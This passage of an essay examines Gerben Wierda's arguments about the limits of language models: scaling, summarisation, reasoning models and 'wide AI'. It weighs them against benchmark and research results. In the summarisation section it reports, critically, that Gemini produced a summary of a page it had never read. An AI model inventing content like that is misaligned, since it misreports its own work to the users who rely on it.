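From this argument, Wierda predicted that LLMs such as GPT would fail to scale, just as IBM's Watson had fizzled for that reason after winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He added that brilliant engineering might still produce "really usable tools", but the fundamental barrier would remain. His forecast contains two claims, that progress from scaling will stall and that there is a point digital AI can never pass.

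Evidence against a stall already existed when he wrote. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of the company's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. The two models used about the same amount of computing, and the extra text helped Chinchilla do better on a large majority of tests.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on an exam and bet that no AI would get A's on such exams before 2029. Aaronson recounts in *On overexcitable children* that GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam three months after ChatGPT's D, and that its training data ended before the exam became public. Caplan admitted he had been wrong.

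Progress had not stalled by late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend.

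Test scores can overstate the ability of a model that does well on exam questions but badly at work. To address this, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

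Companies achieved some of this by training models to work through problems in steps and to use tools, not just by making them bigger. Wierda had allowed for gains from good engineering, so his forecast is harder to judge if it is read narrowly, as a claim about size and raw text alone. But he had also compared LLMs to Watson, which fizzled, and on any ordinary reading that part of the forecast was wrong.

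No score can refute the second claim. Somebody who believes in a final barrier can point to the nearly three in five freelance projects on which the best agent still falls short, and can place the barrier higher if that gap closes. To make the claim testable, Wierda would have had to name a task that digital systems will never do, and he names none in the article. The claim's only support is the argument about real numbers, which fails, so there is little reason to believe in such a barrier.

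### The London talk

By the autumn of 2023 Wierda had studied how LLMs work and could explain them more carefully. On 10 October he gave a talk in London, "The Truth about ChatGPT and Friends", at a European conference for enterprise architects and business process specialists. Some explanations of LLMs covered the mathematics, which Wierda considered irrelevant for most people, and others covered only the results. He wanted to give a non-technical but correct account that showed where the errors come from. One listener told him the talk had made their head "explode a bit" and asked why the story wasn't everywhere.

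An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended, has a list of about 50,000 tokens. The context is all the text the model can use when it generates the next token, including the user's question and the conversation so far. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens of context, whereas a phone's suggestions depend on the last few words. This difference is a large part of why an LLM can keep to a subject and the phone in Wierda's example could not.

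The model predicts the next token from the context using its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and they start out random. During training, a program gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next token, and adjusts all the parameters slightly so that the correct token becomes more likely. GPT-3 was trained this way on some 300 billion tokens. In the Computable article, Wierda had written that ChatGPT distils likely word combinations from a "databank", which is misleading because the finished model has no store of sentences to search.

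To write an answer, the model uses the parameters to calculate a score for every token on its list, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score *z* is *e* to the power *z*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all tokens. For example, if the context is "The capital of the Netherlands is" and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter, say 5 for "Amsterdam", 4 for "The" and 2 for "Rotterdam", their probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The program picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the context and repeats the process. WUR's *ChatGPT*, a guide for students at Wageningen University, explains that the question at each step is which word would most probably come next.

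The example also shows how a mistake can arise. If the program happens to pick "The", the most likely next token is "Hague", where the Dutch government sits, and the resulting sentence is fluent but false. The program follows the same steps when it produces the right answer. A real model would give Amsterdam a much higher probability, but for an obscure fact the probabilities can easily be this close, or the wrong token can have the higher one. ACM Queue calls a system of this kind a "plausibility machine".

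A conversation changes a model's context but not its parameters. Mahowald, in *GPT and Technofetishistic Egotism*, describes how ChatGPT began as a general model given a hidden opening text with instructions to behave like a helpful chatbot, followed by whatever the user typed. A different opening text makes the same model do a different job without retraining. When a chatbot uses something the user mentioned ten minutes ago, either the earlier words are still in the context or the program has put a note of them back into it.

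Before the talk, Wierda had pointed to this difference from people when he told Computable's readers that machine learning is malleable software on fixed hardware, while human thinking runs largely on malleable hardware. A person's brain changes physically during a conversation. This observation is better than the one about real numbers, but it does not describe a permanent limit of digital machines. A company can retrain a model's parameters at any time, and leaves them fixed between versions mainly because retraining is expensive and can damage what the model already does well.

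## Arguments about what language models cannot do, 2024 to 2026

### The missing proposal

Wierda had expected summarising to be one of the jobs LLMs would do reasonably well, because the whole text is in the context and the model should not have to make anything up. In May 2024 he withdrew that view in a post called "When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind".

His main example was a 50-page paper on Dutch pensions. About a quarter of it set out the main proposal, which ChatGPT's summary left out. Wierda concluded that ChatGPT shortens a text rather than summarising it. If 35 sentences of a 40-sentence passage lead up to the 36th and the last four add a few remarks, a good summary has to include the 36th, and the person writing it can only know that by understanding the argument. Somebody who only shortens the passage may keep parts of the rest and leave that sentence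 out.

After having a model summarise a second pension paper, Wierda attributed the failures to two competing influences on the output. The model's parameters steer it towards what people generally write about pensions, and the context steers it towards the paper itself. If the parameters dominate, the summary fills up with remarks that would suit almost any paper on the subject, and if the context dominates, the model shortens the paper's text. A new proposal can be summarised badly in both cases, because the training text does not contain it and the paper may give more space to the background.

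His best example fits only part of this explanation. If a model gave each subject space in proportion to its length, it should have kept a proposal that filled a quarter of the paper. The omission seems more likely to come from the model's parameters, or from some other weakness in how it handles long texts.

Wierda also corrected the post. He had counted a poor result from Gemini, Google's model, as further evidence, but in September 2024 he reported that Gemini had never read the page it was supposed to summarise. When he gave it the text, it did well. Inventing a summary of an unread page is a serious fault, but not the one he was describing, and Gemini's second attempt is evidence against the claim in the post's title.

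Other technology writers had already passed the argument on. Ivan Pepelnjak, who writes about computer networks, had given up on most uses of LLMs but still thought summaries might be an interesting one. He wrote in *Worth Reading* that Wierda had shown him he was wrong. Ben Werdmuller linked to Wierda's post, *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, on his blog and warned newsrooms that automatic takeaways from articles had a huge chance of missing the main points. Neither tested the claim, which rested on a few documents.

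### How a model can find the 36th sentence

The design of an LLM doesn't force it to treat a long passage as important. To generate each token, the model uses a process called attention, in which it compares its current state with every earlier token and gives each one a score. It converts the scores into weights and draws on the earlier text in proportion to them. The model's parameters determine the scores, so training can teach it that words such as "we therefore propose" matter more than the pages before them.

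The effect can be large in Wierda's example of 40 sentences. If all of them had the same score, each would get a weight of 2.5%. If the 36th scored 5 and the others scored 0, its weight would be *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 39), or about 79%. A real model weights tokens rather than sentences and repeats this in many layers, but a single sentence can still outweigh all the rest. Experiments would have to show whether training produces such weights for a pension paper.

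The experiments partly support Wierda. In a 2024 study by Yekyung Kim and colleagues, readers of 26 recent books checked language models' summaries of them. About 90% of the statements by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, were faithful to the book, but the models left out important things and gave too much space to the endings. In work presented in 2025, David Wan and colleagues found that summaries of long texts tended to be faithful to the beginning and end and to neglect the middle. A model could therefore leave out a proposal in the middle of a 50-page paper just because of where it appears.

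In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original scientific texts. They found that the models often turned a limited result, such as a drug helping the patients in one trial, into a general statement that the drug works. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

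News articles are easier to summarise, since journalists put the main point at the top. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues found in a 2024 study that people rated the best models' news summaries about as highly as those of freelance writers. LLMs therefore do summarise, but not reliably enough for someone to skip a paper when a decision depends on it. Wierda's practical advice is sounder than his claim that LLMs do not summarise.

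### When is an error an error?

In a post published on 1 November 2023, Wierda had himself warned against relying on examples of bad output. He argued that calling a wrong answer an "error" implies that understanding is the norm and the error an exception that engineers can fix, so critics who collect such errors strengthen the belief they are trying to weaken. In his view, an LLM always approximates what understanding would produce, and sometimes the approximation is poor. A reader of the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of LLMs, quotes the post at length.

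This is a good account of why lists of blunders persuade so few people. But if wrong answers aren't evidence that understanding has failed, neither is the missing pension proposal. And if right answers are just better approximations, no answer could count in a model's favour. Wierda makes one claim about performance, that LLMs do certain jobs badly, and another about the process inside them. Tests can refute the first, but the second needs evidence about how a model arrives at its answers, and reasoning models have produced a good deal of it.

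### A level of indirection

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Wierda replied in 2025 with the post "Generative AI 'reasoning models' don't reason, even if it seems they do". He sums up the argument on his front page, where he says such models add a certain depth but no reasoning, only another "level of indirection" in the approximation. He calls this sometimes powerful and always costly.

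In computing, a level of indirection is an intermediate stage between a request and its result. An ordinary LLM generates the text of an answer directly from the question. A reasoning model first generates text that looks like the steps towards an answer, then generates the answer with those steps in its context. A comment under a post by Marcus on o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, similarly suggests that training makes the model approximate the form of reasoning steps, which helps with tasks that need such steps but makes the model more expensive and more brittle.

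The extra stage does more than this description suggests. For example, an LLM might have to track a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. It calculates each token with a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). If it has to name the ball's final position at once, those layers must process the whole list, and they will fail if the list is long enough. If it writes down the position after every swap, each step needs only the last position and the next swap.

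William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this in 2023 for transformers, the design behind LLMs. An idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial of the input's length (its square or cube, for instance). Without written steps, it can solve only a class of problems that most theorists believe is much smaller. The "certain depth" that Wierda grants therefore expands what the machine can compute. The theorem shows what a transformer could do with suitable parameters, but training may not find them.

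Experiments on the steps themselves are more favourable to him. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several. In 2024, Merrill and other researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable steps. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A group from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading models with public parameters had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

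These results justify Wierda's warning that text can look like reasoning without being a record of it, but they fit his explanation less well. If a model gains from approximating the text of reasoning steps, dots should not help, because they don't approximate the text of any reasoning. Dots make more sense as extra working space for calculations that the text does not show. The finding that up to 60% of the steps hardly matter also means that at least 40% do.

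Kambhampati's hypothesis is closer to Wierda's. He thinks a model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training text, which is between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the steps work like a person mumbling to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that some of the best-known critical results, from Apple in 2025, were due to a quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw steps.

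Part of the dispute is about what "reasoning" means. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) write that philosophers have long understood reasoning as using symbols to move between stages of understanding. They argue that current models show this is not necessary for many reasoning tasks. Wierda seems to think reasoning requires understanding. By that definition the models are not reasoning, however well they perform, so his title does not predict what they will achieve.

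### Proofs nobody had written before

Mathematics is a hard test of the approximation theory, because a proof with one false step fails however plausible it sounds. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points, among a given number on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether the model had needed outside help, such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. He seemed to find the question almost nonsensical and replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

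Other systems do rely on such a checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, uses Lean. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason the best systems work is that ordinary software guides and verifies the model's output.

A machine could get there by generating plausible text and throwing away the failures only if it were already very good at single steps, including steps in an argument that nobody had written before. If a proof has 500 steps and the machine gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 10²³, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about one in 150, and a checker could find the good attempt. Real systems also correct themselves along the way, so these numbers are only an illustration.

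If reasoning means reaching a new conclusion by valid steps, language models reason, and Wierda's title is wrong. But Lean checks only the finished proof, so the process that produced it could still be something like the retrieval Kambhampati describes, though its scale and precision would make that word rather strained.

The process matters most where no such check exists. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can also trust these systems in fields without verifiable results. For example, no program can certify that a summary of a pension paper contains the main proposal, so a reader who wants to be sure still has to open the paper.

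### Wide AI

In 2025, Wierda also proposed a new category of AI in "Let's call GPT and Friends: 'Wide AI' (and not 'AGI')". Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people in all areas. His third category, wide AI, is for systems that cover many tasks without having general intelligence.

He was responding to a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was confident it could build AGI, and to o3's very good results on a test called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the test to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score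 on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The organisers said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

Wierda thought that conclusions about AGI might come from confusion over the word "learning". He presumably meant the difference between training a model and using it. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, so the model already had some of the skill before it took the test. A former database developer, commenting under Marcus's post, was reminded of "benchmark specials", product versions that database vendors tuned to win one comparison.

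Sceptics found further support in the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reports that it scored 41% and 53% on the original ARC-AGI test at its low and medium settings, but no more than 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The post called this clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence. It also said that a human-level score would not be evidence of general intelligence, so models could fail the test but not pass it. Less than a year later, in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

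Wierda's category has a similar problem, because he doesn't say how wide a system must be to count as general. The category was a fair description in early 2025, when models could discuss almost any subject but still failed at simple puzzles. Models have since become wider and better at learning from a few examples. Interconnects' *Thinking, searching, and acting* (2025) says that when the first reasoning models appeared, critics claimed they would not generalise, and calls that claim "resoundingly false".

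The computer scientist Erik J. Larson, another sceptic, uses the same term in Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, without mentioning Wierda. Larson argues that engineers must always represent a problem in a form a computer can handle and then specify the steps for solving it, which confines the system to one domain. This describes a chess computer well but is much less convincing for LLMs, whose domain is anything that people can write down, including mathematics and computer code.

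Marcus prefers "broad, shallow intelligence". A commenter under his post, probably Wierda, says he came up with "wide" but finds "broad and shallow" more precise. "Wide" now looks like the better term, because it doesn't imply anything about depth, and a model that solves a famous open problem in mathematics is hardly shallow in that subject.

### Good enough and cheap

Wierda has argued that generative AI can still disrupt work because it is cheap, even where its results are worse than a person's.

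Suppose a careful summary by an employee costs €100, a model's summary costs 10 cents, and the model misses the main point one time in ten. If the employee never misses it, the model is still cheaper whenever a miss does less than about €1,000 of damage. That is true of a great many office documents, including all those that nobody would have paid anyone to summarise, but not of the paper on which a pension fund's board bases its policy. The argument therefore fits well with Wierda's complaint about quality, and it doesn't depend on whether the machine understands anything.

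It fits less easily with his description of reasoning models as always costly. They cost more to run than models that answer at once, but the price of a given result has fallen very fast. In December 2025 the organisers of ARC-AGI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original test at $11.64 per puzzle. They estimated that an early version of o3 had cost about $4,500 per puzzle a year earlier, for a slightly lower score.

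Low prices also help bad material spread. Wierda coined the word "AI-slopcast" for a podcast that generative AI had made from one of his posts, and he called the post its victim. A human producer would be unlikely to spend a working day turning a post about IT architecture into a broadcast, but with AI someone can decide to do it without any thought.

Wierda discussed generative AI's effect on complexity in an interview of 20 May 2025, Transformational Blueprints' *Why You Shouldn’t Become an EA with Gerben Wierda* (2025). According to the podcast's chapter list, this took less than two and a half of the 47 minutes, directly after the complexity crunch. If AI makes new programs almost free, organisations will have more of them to keep consistent. Google's DORA research programme found some sign of this in 2024: greater use of AI was associated with less stable software releases. But AI can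 also search old code for everything that depends on a rule and rewrite it, which is the expensive part of the crunch. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on whether organisations spend the savings on new systems or on repairing old ones.

### AGI, superintelligence and catastrophe

In the summary of his 2024 talks, Wierda repeated his 2023 forecast that a complexity crunch is coming, not a singularity. Most of the dangers he writes about come from humans. In a post on whether humans are still "top dog", he argues that information technology, especially social media, exposes serious weaknesses in human intelligence. He hopes people are intelligent enough to accept that they are not very intelligent, and thinks this may be harder for them than accepting the ideas of Copernicus or Darwin.

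In a short article first published on LinkedIn, Wierda also suggests that machines lack imagination, which he says plays a key role in intelligence, and that self-driving cars may therefore need true intelligence, beyond reacting to sensors. This idea is easier to test than most of his others. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that the company's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had far fewer serious crashes than people driving in the same cities. Either such driving needs less imagination than Wierda thought, or the cars' software has an adequate substitute for it.

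Wierda is not known to have said whether AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and his other views do not imply an answer. Someone who denies that LLMs understand anything could consider them harmless, or could worry about powerful systems that act without understanding. Wierda's early warning about swindlers and dictators did not depend on machines being intelligent.

Wierda has no known posts about AI from 2026. His three articles on the new version of ArchiMate seem to be later than his posts on reasoning models and wide AI. In them he writes that the mid-2025 draft came out "last summer", so they date from between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. He wrote his arguments about reasoning before a model had solved the unit distance problem, and he is not known to have revised them since.
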